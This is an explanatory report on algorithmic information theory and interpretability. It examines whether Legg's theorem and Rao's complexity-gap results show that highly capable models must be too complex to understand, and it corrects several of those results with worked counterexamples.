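# Which complexity measure limits how interpretable a highly capable model can be

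## The claim that powerful models must be uninterpretable, and the terms it needs

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained machine-learning model turns its inputs into outputs. This is hard because nobody writes such a model line by line. Instead, a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs are good, and the finished weights are unlabeled. Many researchers treat this difficulty as a practical obstacle. Others think part of it is permanent, because they believe a very capable model has to be too complex for people to understand. Their argument draws on algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the complexity of an object by the computer programs that can produce it. The theory includes several such measures, and an object can be complex by one measure and simple by another.

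An exchange on the forum LessWrong in September 2025 shows why the choice of complexity measure matters. Thane Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations (roughly, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), had posted *Research Agenda* (2025), a plan for building a "world-model" that people could open and read. This world-model would be a store of knowledge about the world, powerful enough to help solve the safety problems of advanced AI. Reading it would be hard, comparable to learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together, but it would not require a philosophical breakthrough. The model would have a top-down hierarchy that lets a reader "quickly navigate to specific information in it".

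A commenter doubted that one model could be both that powerful and that readable, citing a theorem from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The theorem implies that a program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. The commenter concluded that, among predictors a real computer can run, more capable ones are more complicated.

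Ruthenis, who knew the result but not in depth, answered that it concerns only Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A high value does not make something an irreducible mess. Wikipedia has far more Kolmogorov complexity than a human mind can hold at once, but people use it every day by looking up only the article they want.

Wikipedia works as a counterexample because one large, usable object is enough to refute the inference from "large" to "unusable". But it gives little reason to expect that a trained model will be similarly usable, since Wikipedia's editors wrote it for readers and supplied the titles, links and categories. Ruthenis supports that expectation with a separate argument, that people already carry a readable model of the world in their heads and manage its size by breaking things into parts (a body into organs, tissues and cells).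 This is only a partial precedent, because people follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and Ruthenis concedes in a footnote to the agenda that some of what a mind contains may be accessible only through intuition.

The commenter named Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) as the closest to the pessimistic view. Wyeth uses the same theorem and calls the result "intuitive speculation". Wyeth observes that the procedure for training a transformer, the network design behind current language models, is fairly simple, while the resulting language model is highly complicated. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it "looks like noise". That phrase has an exact meaning, which depends on a few definitions.

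### Programs and shortest descriptions

A universal machine is a computer that can carry out any program, given enough time and memory. A laptop is one, apart from its finite memory. Fix such a machine, call it U, and write programs and outputs alike as strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop.

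Three strings show how the measure works. The first is a million zeros. A program for it needs only an instruction to print zeros and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write, so K is tiny. The second is the first million digits of pi. They take up about 3.3 million bits and look patternless, but a program of a few lines can compute them, so K is again small. The third is a record of a million flips of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole record, so K is about a million bits.

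K is defined relative to a particular machine U, and a string may be easier to describe in one programming language than in another. But as Legg notes, changing the machine shifts K by at most an additive constant. Let V be a second universal machine. Since U can carry out any program, it can run an interpreter that imitates V. Putting that interpreter in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output. If the interpreter is c bits long, K measured on U exceeds K measured on V by at most c for every string x. The same argument applies in the other direction.

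The constant c can be large. An engineer could design a machine that prints one particular record of a million coin flips whenever its program is the single bit 1, so the record's complexity on that machine would be one bit. But any interpreter for the machine would have to contain the record, so c would be about a million bits. K therefore means little for a single short string, but a good deal for long strings on a machine with no such data built in.

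Ruthenis relies on this independence. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other by adding an interpreter of fixed length, so translating a world-model into a language that people read, such as Python, should also add only a fixed length. But the mathematics guarantees only a Python program that consists of an interpreter followed by the original alien code, unaltered, which is no easier to read. The agenda therefore depends mostly on a further hypothesis, which Ruthenis states: the world itself breaks into parts in such a way that its shortest description in a readable language proceeds by small, understandable steps.

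### Why most strings are incompressible

A string is incompressible if its shortest program is about as long as the string itself. A counting argument shows that nearly all strings are incompressible. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^k has a program that is more than k bits shorter than the string. For the coin flips, the chance that a program more than 20 bits shorter than the plain record can print it is below one in a million.

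The shortest program for any string is itself incompressible, up to a constant. Suppose q is the shortest program for x, and some much shorter program prints q. Running that shorter program and then executing its output would produce x from fewer bits than q has, which contradicts the choice of q. This standard result underlies Wyeth's remark about noise, because a description with no redundancy has no pattern left to exploit.

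Ruthenis expects the shortest lossless description of the world to be a neat hierarchy, because stating each shared fact only once saves space. This sounds like the opposite of the previous claim, but both can be true, because a program can consist of well-chosen subroutines, each written once, while its bits pass every test for randomness. But names, headings and an index take up bits, and the shortest program leaves out anything the machine doesn't need. Ruthenis expects some trouble of this kind, calling it "code-golfing" (programmers' slang for squeezing code into the fewest characters), and hopes that practical tinkering will deal with it.

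### Entropy

People often measure randomness by entropy, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948, before K existed. Entropy is defined for a source of strings, unlike K, which is defined for a single string. If a source produces outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all outcomes. This is the average number of bits per outcome that the best code would use. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per flip, so the best code compresses a record of a million flips to about 470,000 bits on average.

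For long strings from a source that is easy to describe, average K is close to entropy. For a single string, the two can differ greatly. If a fair coin lands tails a million times in a row, the entropy of a million flips is still a million bits, but K of that record is tiny. A string can also have a short, complete explanation that its statistics don't reveal. For example, estimating entropy from the frequencies of pi's digits gives about 3.3 bits per digit, the same as for random digits, even though a short program generates pi.

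### What no program can compute

Finding the short program is a separate problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that applies the decider to its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The decider would then be wrong about that program.

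K is uncomputable for a related reason. If a program could calculate K, a slightly longer one could search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion. The longer program might take only a few thousand bits, yet it would print a string that by definition has no program under a billion bits, which is a contradiction. A computer can still find upper limits on K, because K is no larger than the combined length of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it. But nobody can compute the exact K of a trained network, and failing to compress one does not prove that it has no short description.

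In this report, "halting information" means facts about which programs eventually stop. About n bits of it are enough to determine which of the exponentially many programs of up to n bits stop, something no program could determine unaided. Suppose an oracle gives us the number of these programs that stop, which fits in about n bits. We can then run them all in parallel until that many have stopped, and we know that the rest never will.

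### Close to the shortest, and the four measures

K is the length of the shortest program. Other measures depend on a program's internal structure or running time, and these should not consider only the shortest program, because a different machine might favour a different program by a few bits. Researchers therefore set a significance level, which is the number of bits by which a description may exceed the shortest one and still count. In the earlier example of the digits of pi, the shortest program may use a slow formula, and one 50 bits longer may use a fast one. At a significance level of 0 only the slow program counts, and at 50 both do. At 3.3 million, the program that simply contains the digits also counts, so descriptions no longer have to be short.

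With that in place, the four measures under examination are these.

- Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object.
- Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced, is the running time of the fastest program that outputs the object and is close to the shortest.
- Sophistication comes from Moshe Koppel, and starts by splitting a description into a model, which holds the regularities, and data, which pick out the object given the model; it is the length of the smallest model in any such description that is close to the shortest.
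- Effective complexity, from Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, is the length of the shortest description of a probability distribution that captures the object's regularities.

The last three exist largely because K is highest for records of coin flips, which few people would call intricate.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

"Interpretable" is as ambiguous as "complex", and the 2025 exchange depends on this ambiguity at least as much. In one sense, a model is interpretable if it has a short faithful explanation, meaning a short text from which a reader could compute the model's behaviour exactly or to any chosen accuracy. K is directly relevant to this sense, since a program that reproduces the behaviour is such a text. In a second sense, a model is interpretable if someone who has the explanation can quickly work out the behaviour from it. In a third, a model is interpretable if it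 is navigable, meaning organised so that a reader can answer a question by finding and reading a small part of the whole.

A system's description length, the computation needed to run it, and how easily a person can understand or use it are different properties. A program that plays perfect chess fits on a page or two. It follows every line of play to the end of the game, then chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. Anyone can learn this complete explanation in an afternoon, but no computer could finish the calculation for the opening move. A telephone directory with a million names in alphabetical order and a random number beside each has no short description, yet a child can look up a number in it within a minute. Encrypting the directory with a short key makes it useless to a reader without the key. But its Kolmogorov complexity (K) barely changes, because a short program turns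 either version into the other, so no theorem stated only in terms of K can distinguish the two directories.

A trained network's behaviour on one input is easy to work out in the sense that concerns time, because a language model takes only a fraction of a second to produce its next word. But safety questions usually cover all inputs at once, such as whether any prompt would make the model reveal a password. The halting problem rules out a method that always answers such questions for programs in general. It doesn't rule one out for a network of fixed size with a limit on the length of its input, since one could in principle try every input, but there are far too many to try in practice.

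The commenter argues from the length of the shortest program to a claim about what people can understand. That step needs a premise about how people understand large things, perhaps that they must take in the whole at once, and Wikipedia is evidence against that premise. Ruthenis's side also has a gap, because although a large object can be navigable, a predictor as powerful as the agenda requires may have no navigable form, or one that nobody could find.

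## Legg's theorem on the size of powerful predictors

Legg's theorem sets a minimum length for any program that can learn a certain very large class of sequences. The same paper describes a program close to that minimum. The two short proofs together show what the extra length is for, which matters more for interpretability than the amount.

### Learning a sequence in the limit

Legg works with infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can write out symbol by symbol. The complexity of such a sequence, like that of a finite string, is the length of the shortest program that writes it out. A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and always outputs a guess at the next symbol, so a program that hangs on some inputs does not count.

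A predictor p learns to predict a sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is some point m after which it makes no more mistakes:

p(x₁…x_k) = x_(k+1) for every k ≥ m.

This standard lets the predictor use any amount of time and memory and make any finite number of mistakes, and nobody has to know when the mistakes will end. But they must end eventually, so a predictor that keeps making one mistake in every million symbols never learns the sequence.

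Any single computable sequence is easy to predict. Given a program that writes the sequence, a predictor can count the symbols so far, run the program until it writes one more, and output that symbol. This predictor is only a fixed number of bits longer than the program. It is harder to determine how many different sequences one predictor can handle.

### A sequence on which the predictor is always wrong

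No predictor learns every computable sequence. For any predictor p, we can build a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the earlier symbols, so p is wrong at every step.

Suppose, for example, that p first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The opposite sequence starts with 1, so p guesses 1 next, which makes the second symbol 0. Continuing this way gives 101010…, an easily predictable sequence in which p guesses every symbol wrong.

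Legg's theorem relies on the opposite sequence being hardly more complex than the predictor p. A program that generates this sequence needs only the shortest program for p and a fixed loop that runs p and flips its output. If the loop takes c bits, the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the trick to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Putnam showed that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern, and Legg added a count of the bits a powerful predictor needs.

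Letting the predictor output probabilities does not help much. In *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, Leshem (2026) constructs a sequence by computing the predictor's probability for a 1 to within one sixth at each step, then writing 0 if the estimate is at least one half and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore always gives the next symbol a probability below two thirds. Its expected number of mistakes grows by at least a third per symbol, while a predictor that contains the program for this sequence makes none.

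### The lower limit, and a predictor that nearly reaches it

Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn its own opposite sequence, so the complexity of that sequence must be more than n. But that complexity is also at most K(p) + c. It follows that

K(p) > n − c.

That is the whole proof. It does not reveal what a predictor would do with those n bits, but Legg's matching construction does.

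There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, and every sequence of complexity up to n comes from one of them. A predictor that runs them all, discards those that disagree with the data, and follows one that is left faces a form of the halting problem, because some programs write a few symbols and then never write another, and the predictor cannot tell which. It may wait forever if it waits for every program, but if it stops waiting after a fixed time, it may discard the only correct program because that program is slow.

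Legg solves this by building a single number, h, into the predictor, where h is how many of these programs write forever. The predictor guesses symbol k+1 as follows.

1. It runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have each written k+1 symbols.
2. It keeps the outputs whose first k symbols match the data.
3. It outputs the next symbol of a match. If two matches disagree, it uses the one whose program comes first in a fixed order, and if nothing matches it outputs a fixed symbol.

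Step 1 always ends, because h of the programs write forever. Early on, the first h programs to reach the required length may include some that later stop writing. There are finitely many of those, and each stops at some length, so beyond the longest of these lengths only the h programs that write forever can get that far. After enough further data, any two different sequences among the h will have differed in at least one position, and from then on the predictor is always right.

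Since h is less than 2^(n+1), writing it in a form the program can read takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n+1) bits, or roughly 114 bits for n = 100. The instructions add a fixed number of bits, the same for every n. The smallest predictor that learns everything up to complexity n is therefore between n and n + O(log n) bits long, give or take a constant, where O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n.

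Nearly all of those bits are h, which is halting information. It contains nothing about language, physics or any other subject, and it is the same number whatever data the predictor later receives. The lower limit implies that h has no description much shorter than itself, so it looks like a record of coin flips. For the same reason, this predictor has low logical depth and low sophistication.

Yet the predictor is not hard to understand. Three numbered steps explain how it works, and one sentence explains what h means. An explanation that let someone compute its guesses would have to include h, so it could not be much shorter than n bits. For n equal to a million, that means copying out a 125-kilobyte number. The smallest predictor that satisfies the theorem is therefore very impractical to run, but it is a poor example of a program too complex for people to understand.

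### Complex sequences that simple predictors can learn

A predictor can be much simpler than the sequence it learns to predict, although people who cite the theorem in discussions of AI often shorten it to the claim that a predictor must be as complex as what it predicts. Legg's own paper contains a counterexample, a sequence of a million coin flips followed by zeros forever. The sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but a program of a few bits that always outputs 0 learns to predict it, getting about half of the flips wrong and everything afterwards right. The same program would work if the sequence began with a billion flips.

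This example may seem unconvincing because the complex part is over before the predictor succeeds. Legg also mentions repeating strings, which are more convincing. Suppose a predictor looks for the shortest block whose repetition fits all the data so far, and predicts that the repetition will continue. If the data consist of one random million-bit block repeated forever, the predictor makes many mistakes during the first pass and none after it. The complexity of the block matters at every later step, but the predictor gets the block from the data and doesn't need to contain it beforehand.

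The theorem is about predictors that learn all sequences of complexity up to n, but the slogan extends this to any one sequence of complexity n. The slogan is true for some individual sequences, which Legg constructs. He combines all predictors shorter than n bits into one that always follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far, then builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the combined predictor predicts. The predictor being followed is wrong at every step, so none of them ever stops making mistakes. The resulting sequence has complexity of about n, and no predictor shorter than n bits can learn it.

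A correct statement close to the slogan takes account of the mistakes a predictor makes on the way. Anyone who has a predictor and a list of the places where it goes wrong can rebuild the sequence, by running the predictor and flipping its output at those places. Leshem uses this to limit the complexity per symbol of a sequence in the long run. For a finite string x of N bits, on which p is wrong a fraction γ of the time, the same argument gives roughly

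K(x) ≤ K(p) + N·H(γ),

where H(γ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability γ. Take a string of a billion bits whose complexity is 500 million bits, and a predictor that is wrong on 1 percent of it. The list of mistakes takes about 81 million bits, so the predictor itself must account for the other 419 million.

A model that has to be correct from the start, without first learning from the data in front of it, must already contain the information it needs. This is a good reason to expect a language model that answers factual questions from memory to be large. But the same reasoning applies to an encyclopedia, which is large but readable, so it gives no reason to think the model must be unreadable.

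### Paying in length or in time

The sequences that only large predictors can learn are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one fixed predictor learns every sequence, however complex, for which some program writes the k-th symbol within 2^k steps for all sufficiently large k. After k symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to k bits for 2^(k+1) steps each and predicts with the first one that matches the data. It does not need h, because the time limit determines when to give up on a program. Legg notes that a faster-growing limit, such as 2^(2^k), would also work.

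By the 300th symbol, the limit of 2^k steps is already larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so any sequence that a real computer could keep producing falls well within it. For such sequences, the theorem's lower limit on length no longer applies.

Leshem proves a related result that also covers the number of mistakes. It concerns primitive recursive programs, which use only loops whose number of repetitions is settled before the loop begins, so they always stop. They include practically every algorithm in ordinary use, as well as many whose running times are astronomical. Leshem's predictor averages the guesses of a growing list of primitive recursive forecasters, giving more weight to those with better records. After N symbols, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of forecaster number e by at most

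e(e+1)/2 + √N · (ln((e+1)(e+2)) + 0.43).

For forecaster number 1,000 and a trillion symbols, this is about 15 million extra mistakes, or 15 per million symbols. The method works for any class of predictors that a program can list and run, provided each one always answers. The class of all computable predictors doesn't qualify, because no program can list exactly the programs that always answer.

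So a short predictor can be very general, but slow. Suppose someone wants to predict every sequence that a program of up to 100 bits can write within some time limit per symbol. A short predictor can do this by running all of those programs for each symbol, which takes about 2^101, or 2.5 × 10^30, runs. A computer that completed a billion billion runs every second would need about 80,000 years per symbol. If the programmer already knows the right 100-bit program, including it in the predictor adds 100 bits and reduces the work to one run per symbol.

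Leonid Levin's measure of complexity expresses both costs in a single unit. It appears in Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first came out in 1984. In the notation of Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, it is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time), over all programs p that output x.

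Adding one bit to a program's length counts the same as doubling its running time. This equivalence comes from a search method, also Levin's, for problems whose answers are quick to check. The method runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of l bits a 2^(−l) share of the computer's time. If that program would solve the problem in t steps on its own, the search takes about 2^l × t steps, the base-2 logarithm of which is l + log₂ t. No method is faster by more than a constant factor, but Hutter notes that the constant is too large for the search to be usable in this form.

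The two predictors for 100-bit programs score almost the same on this measure. Let t be the time per symbol that one program takes to run. The predictor with the right program built in scores 100 + log₂ t, and the one that runs all the programs scores 101 + log₂ t, plus a fixed amount of code in each case. The second predictor is about a hundred bits shorter because it doesn't store the right program, but it takes about 2¹⁰¹ times as long to run, which adds about as much to its score.

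A predictor can also use less computation at the expense of more mistakes. It can try the programs one at a time, moving to the next whenever the current one gets a symbol wrong. This requires only a short program and one run per symbol, and the predictor still learns in Legg's sense, but it may make about 2^101 mistakes first. If it instead runs all the programs, it can take a majority vote among those that still fit the data. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so it makes no more than about a hundred mistakes. Legg's definition of learning doesn't distinguish between the two predictors, although only the second could make useful predictions within a human lifetime, and only with enough computing power.

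The lower limit on a predictor's complexity returns if complexity includes running time. Flipping a predictor's output takes almost no time, so the sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts has about the same complexity as the predictor, counting length and time together. Legg points out that the proof therefore holds for any measure on which flipping a bit adds little complexity. On a measure like Levin's, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n, so it cannot be both very short and very fast. Trying programs one at a time does not avoid this limit, because sequences of complexity up to n include those from very short programs that take nearly 2^n steps per symbol, and the predictor would have to run these too. Since this version of the theorem limits length and time combined, a developer who has more computation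 available may use a shorter predictor.

### What a real model has to learn

These lower limits apply to a predictor that learns every sequence up to some level of complexity, including sequences constructed only to make other predictors fail. Nobody needs a model that can learn all of these. Sterkenburg stresses that every computable learning method has restrictive assumptions, which help it on some kinds of data and make it fail on others. Developers try to find assumptions that suit the data their model is for, such as text or proteins.

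A standard language model does not meet Legg's condition even for small n. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats such a model as equivalent to a finite-state Markov chain, a system whose next output depends only on which of finitely many states it is in. Here the state is the text in the model's context window, the limited stretch of recent text that the model can take into account. Consider a sequence with ever-longer runs of zeros:

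1 0 1 00 1 000 1 0000 1 …

A few lines of code can generate the sequence. But once the runs of zeros are longer than the model's window, the window holds only zeros both in the middle of a run and at its end. The model's top guess is therefore the same in both places, and it is wrong in one of them. This repeats with every run, so the model never learns the sequence.

The shortest program for this sequence is perhaps a few hundred bits long, depending on the machine. A fixed-window model fails Legg's condition for any n above that, so the theorem implies only that the model has at least a few hundred bits. The weights of a large model take up many billions of bits. Legg's theorem doesn't explain that size, and stored knowledge is a much better candidate. A model that can write notes to a file and read them back could keep count of the zeros, but to meet the condition it would also have to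 learn all the other sequences of complexity up to n.

In theory, a longer predictor can easily be less powerful than a shorter one. For example, a predictor that stores a million random strings in a table, and is useless on anything else, is far longer than Legg's fixed predictor for sequences with a time limit, but learns far less. Among the models companies build, the more capable ones may well tend to be longer, but showing this would take evidence about those models.

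### A short learner and a large trained model

Another question is whether the theorem should apply to the short training procedure or to the large model it produces. Wyeth drew this contrast in the earlier essay and develops it in *Paradigms for computation* (2025). Wyeth thinks Legg's result essentially rules out a simple, general learner that performs well from the start. But Wyeth considers using it against simple training procedures "an easy misapplication", because there is no hard division between an algorithm and its input.

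The training procedure can be treated as a predictor that has seen no data yet. Because it is short, a short program can generate a sequence that contradicts its every prediction. After training, the predictor consists of the procedure and the data it has read, so a program that contradicts the trained model's predictions has to contain either the model or the data needed to recreate it. Training can thus turn a learner that some simple sequence defeats into one that perhaps only complex sequences can defeat. Wyeth gives the extreme example of a simple program that reads the first part of its input as the code of another learning algorithm, which can be arbitrarily complex, and then runs it.

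Let T be the training program, including any random numbers it uses, D the training data and M the finished model. Since running T on D produces M,

K(M) ≤ K(T) + K(D) + c.

A short T can therefore produce a very complex M if the data are complex, but training on a million zeros could produce a model with a very short description. A person can understand every line of T and still know very little about M, so a plan like Ruthenis's has to be judged by the world-model it produces.

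The pessimistic argument overlooks a consequence of the same inequality. For anyone who already has the data, the training script T is a complete description of M, because running it again gives exactly the same weights. T may be only a few thousand lines long, and it counts as a faithful explanation because one can compute the model's behaviour from it. But it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted to know why the model gave a certain answer, so the difficulty in this case cannot be the length of the description.

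### What a formal system cannot certify

Legg's last theorem limits what a formal system can prove about powerful predictors. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to list everything that follows from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Legg shows that some claims about predictors are statements of this kind. For each consistent system rich enough to express these claims, there is a number m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Such predictors do exist, because the construction with h supplies one for every n.

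The argument uses a program that searches the system's proofs one by one. It stops at the first proof that some predictor p learns everything up to complexity n, and prints p. The program needs a description of the formal system, whose length is fixed, and the number n, which takes about log n bits. If it ever stopped, p would have a description of about log n bits plus a constant. But a predictor with that ability needs about n bits. For large n this is a contradiction, so the program never stops, and the system contains no such proof. The inequality for the length of p is reversed in Legg's original paper and correct in Legg, Poland and Zeugmann's *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (2008). Both papers give an estimate for m on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine.

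For example, when n = 2,000, mathematicians can write out the full code of the predictor with h, leaving a blank for h, and prove that it learns every sequence up to complexity 2,000 if the number in the blank is correct. They can also prove that a correct number exists and is below 2^2001. But if m is near 1,000, they cannot prove from their axioms that any particular number makes the predictor work, even though they understand the predictor as well as anyone understands a program.

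The theorem supports much less than Legg's broader conclusion that mathematics has limited power to analyse intelligent systems in general and that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. It rules out proofs of one property, success on every sequence up to n, and experiments cannot establish that property either, since no finite number of tests covers infinitely many symbols. Narrower guarantees remain possible, even for very general predictors. For example, Leshem's limit on extra mistakes holds for every sequence, and it has an ordinary proof because it compares the predictor only with forecasters that a program can list.

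Questions about the safety of a particular model are usually narrower still. For example, a network can receive only finitely many prompts, so if none of them makes it reveal a password, checking every prompt would in principle prove this. Legg's theorem doesn't rule out a shorter proof, but it doesn't help find one either.

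## Theorems that measure an explanation by its length

Legg's theorem limits the length of a predictor. Deriving a limit on human understanding from it requires a further premise about explanations. Two recent papers try to supply that premise by proving theorems about the explanation itself, which both measure by its length in bits.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, lists brevity among the most common stand-ins for interpretability, since people cope badly with too much information. The review adds that only tests with people can measure interpretability itself. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that a complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input always exists and is a valid explanation of the output, but is too long to help anyone understand that output.

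### Rao's definition and the gap theorem

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f. K(g) is the length of the shortest program that computes g(x) for every input x. Rao counts g as interpretable if K(g) ≤ k, where the threshold k stands for how much people can take in.

Under this definition, the program for perfect chess passes at a low threshold even though it is unusable. The telephone directory is easy to use, but if its million random numbers have seven digits each, it fails at any threshold below about 23 million bits.

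Rao's main result, the complexity gap theorem, is that if K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. This is because if g and f agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

The theorem guarantees only that a shorter explanation is wrong on at least one input. Suppose a bank's system reads applications of 1,000 bits and approves or rejects them by a one-line rule, except that a programmer has made it reverse its decision on one randomly chosen application. K(f) is then about 1,000 bits more than the complexity of the rule, but the rule gives the wrong decision on only one of the 2^1000 possible applications. That error would matter to an auditor looking for hidden triggers, but not to someone who wants to know how the bank treats ordinary applicants.

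Listing the mistakes gives a somewhat sharper result, as it did for predictors. If f is a yes/no function, it can be computed from g and a list of the inputs on which g is wrong, so the list must take at least about K(f) − K(g) bits. In the bank example, the list has a single entry of 1,000 bits, which accounts for the whole gap. A prompt of 1,000 characters takes about 7,000 bits. If a model that answers yes or no to such prompts is 7 billion bits more complex than its explanation, the two must disagree on at least about a million prompts. Those are a tiny fraction of the 2^7000 possible prompts, and people may never type any of them.

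### Average error and random functions

Rao also claims that any explanation less complex than f has an average error above zero, where average error is the expected error on inputs drawn from some probability distribution. This is true if every input has some chance of occurring, but false if some inputs have none. Suppose f answers "no" to every input that can occur and gives random answers to a million inputs that can't. K(f) is then about a million bits, but the explanation "always no" has an average error of zero.

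Rao's proof replaces f with a simpler function that agrees with f on the inputs that occur, and Rao wrongly concludes that f must be simple too. One could recover f by correcting the simpler function on the remaining inputs, but describing those corrections can take a million bits. Rao's next theorem, that a perfect explanation must have complexity K(f), has the same flaw when error is averaged over inputs, though it holds when a single wrong input counts as an error. This matters for language models because nearly all of their possible inputs are gibberish that no user will send, and a model's complexity on those inputs doesn't limit how well a short explanation can fit its behaviour in use.

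Another theorem concerns a function that assigns a random yes or no to each of the N = 2^n inputs of n bits. Rao claims that, almost certainly, every explanation of up to about N − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For n = 20, the full table of answers has 1,048,576 bits, and the claim covers explanations nearly that long.

A crude explanation does better by storing the right answers for the first 60 percent of the inputs and giving "no" for the rest. It takes about 0.6N bits and is wrong on only about 20 percent of all inputs, because "no" is the right answer for about half of the rest.

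The mistake comes at the end of a counting argument. The chance that any one explanation agrees with a random table on at least three quarters of its entries is at most e^(−N/8), or about 2^(−0.18N). There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of up to k bits, so the chance that at least one of them does this well is less than

2^(k+1) × 2^(−0.18N).

This bound is small only if k is below about 0.18N. Rao uses it with k close to N, where it is roughly 2^(0.82N). That is greater than 1, so it places no limit on a probability.

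The true threshold is near 0.19N. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that every possible table is close to some table in a fairly small collection. About (1 − H(δ))N bits, plus terms that grow far more slowly, are enough to specify one that is wrong on at most a fraction δ of the entries, where H(δ) is again the entropy of a biased coin. For an error of 25 percent this is 0.19N, or about 198,000 bits when n = 20. For 1 percent it is 0.92N, which is still in the range where Rao claims an error of at least 25 percent.

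The corrected theorem is still strong, since even a rough explanation of a random function must be almost a fifth as long as the full table. But trained models are mostly unlike random functions. Knowing a random function's outputs for some inputs doesn't help predict the others, so a network can learn one only by memorising it. If a network does well on examples outside its training data, its behaviour on them must have some pattern. Rao suggests that complex systems may resemble random functions in certain regions of their input space. The theorem would apply there, but someone would first have to find such a region.

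### Smooth functions and single predictions

For smooth functions, Rao gives a limit that depends on the number of inputs. Suppose a function f takes d numbers between 0 and 1, and moving the input by a distance s changes the output by at most L × s. One way to explain f to within an error of δ is to divide the input space into a grid of cubes and record the value of f at the centre of each. With m cubes along each side, no point is farther than √d/(2m) from the nearest centre, so m = L√d/(2δ), rounded up, is enough. The explanation then has m^d entries. For L = 1 and δ = 0.1, that means 64 entries for two inputs and about 10^170 for a hundred.

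Rao concludes that the length of any reasonably accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But the grid gives only an upper limit on the length needed. For example, the average of a hundred inputs is a smooth function that one line explains exactly. Rao also states that an explanation of k bits always has an error of at least some multiple of L/2^(k/d). A constant function is a counterexample, because a tiny program reproduces it with no error. The proof treats L, the most that f may vary, as the amount that f must vary.

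Some smooth functions need enormous explanations. Suppose a function has a bump in each cube, pointing up or down according to a coin flip, and each bump is tall enough that an explanation accurate to δ must get its direction right. The explanation must then contain about one random bit per cube. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, four such bumps fit along each side, so a function with a hundred inputs has about 10^60 of them. No real network computes a typical function of this kind, because its weights completely describe what it computes and take up perhaps 10^12 or 10^13 bits. The exponential growth therefore stops mattering once it passes the size of the network. Rao proves in an earlier theorem that no explanation needs to be more complex than the model.

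Rao's last bound of this type is for local explanations, which need to be right only within some distance r of a particular input. Rao claims that these take only about log(Lr/δ) bits and offers this as a justification for LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to the model's output. The proof works only if r is at most δ/L. Within that distance f cannot change by more than δ, so a single number describes it. An applicant rejected by a bank would learn only that almost identical applicants get almost the same score, which gives no reason for the score. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao describes a program that looks up the right value for each small region, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. If f has a thousand random bumps in the neighbourhood, the explanation needs about a thousand bits.

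### The consequences for regulation

Rao derives a "trilemma" for governments from these results: no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. Rao argues that if capabilities are unrestricted, K(f) can exceed any threshold for what people can interpret, and every interpretable explanation then has more than negligible error.

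Neither step is justified. A system can play perfect chess and have a very small K(f), so high capability doesn't require high complexity. The error that the gap theorem guarantees also doesn't grow with the gap. The theorem guarantees only one wrong answer for a system that answers yes or no, and the guaranteed error can be arbitrarily small for a system that outputs real numbers.

The trilemma does apply to a rule that requires a short explanation with no mistakes on any possible input, but Rao's examples of existing rules are less demanding. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who use a high-risk system can interpret its output, and Rao suspects that this conflicts with the requirement that the system be accurate. But a person can interpret one output without a short program that reproduces all the system's other outputs. Rao advises regulators to specify both how complex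 an explanation may be and how much error they will tolerate, which seems sensible even without the theorem.

### Trading length against performance

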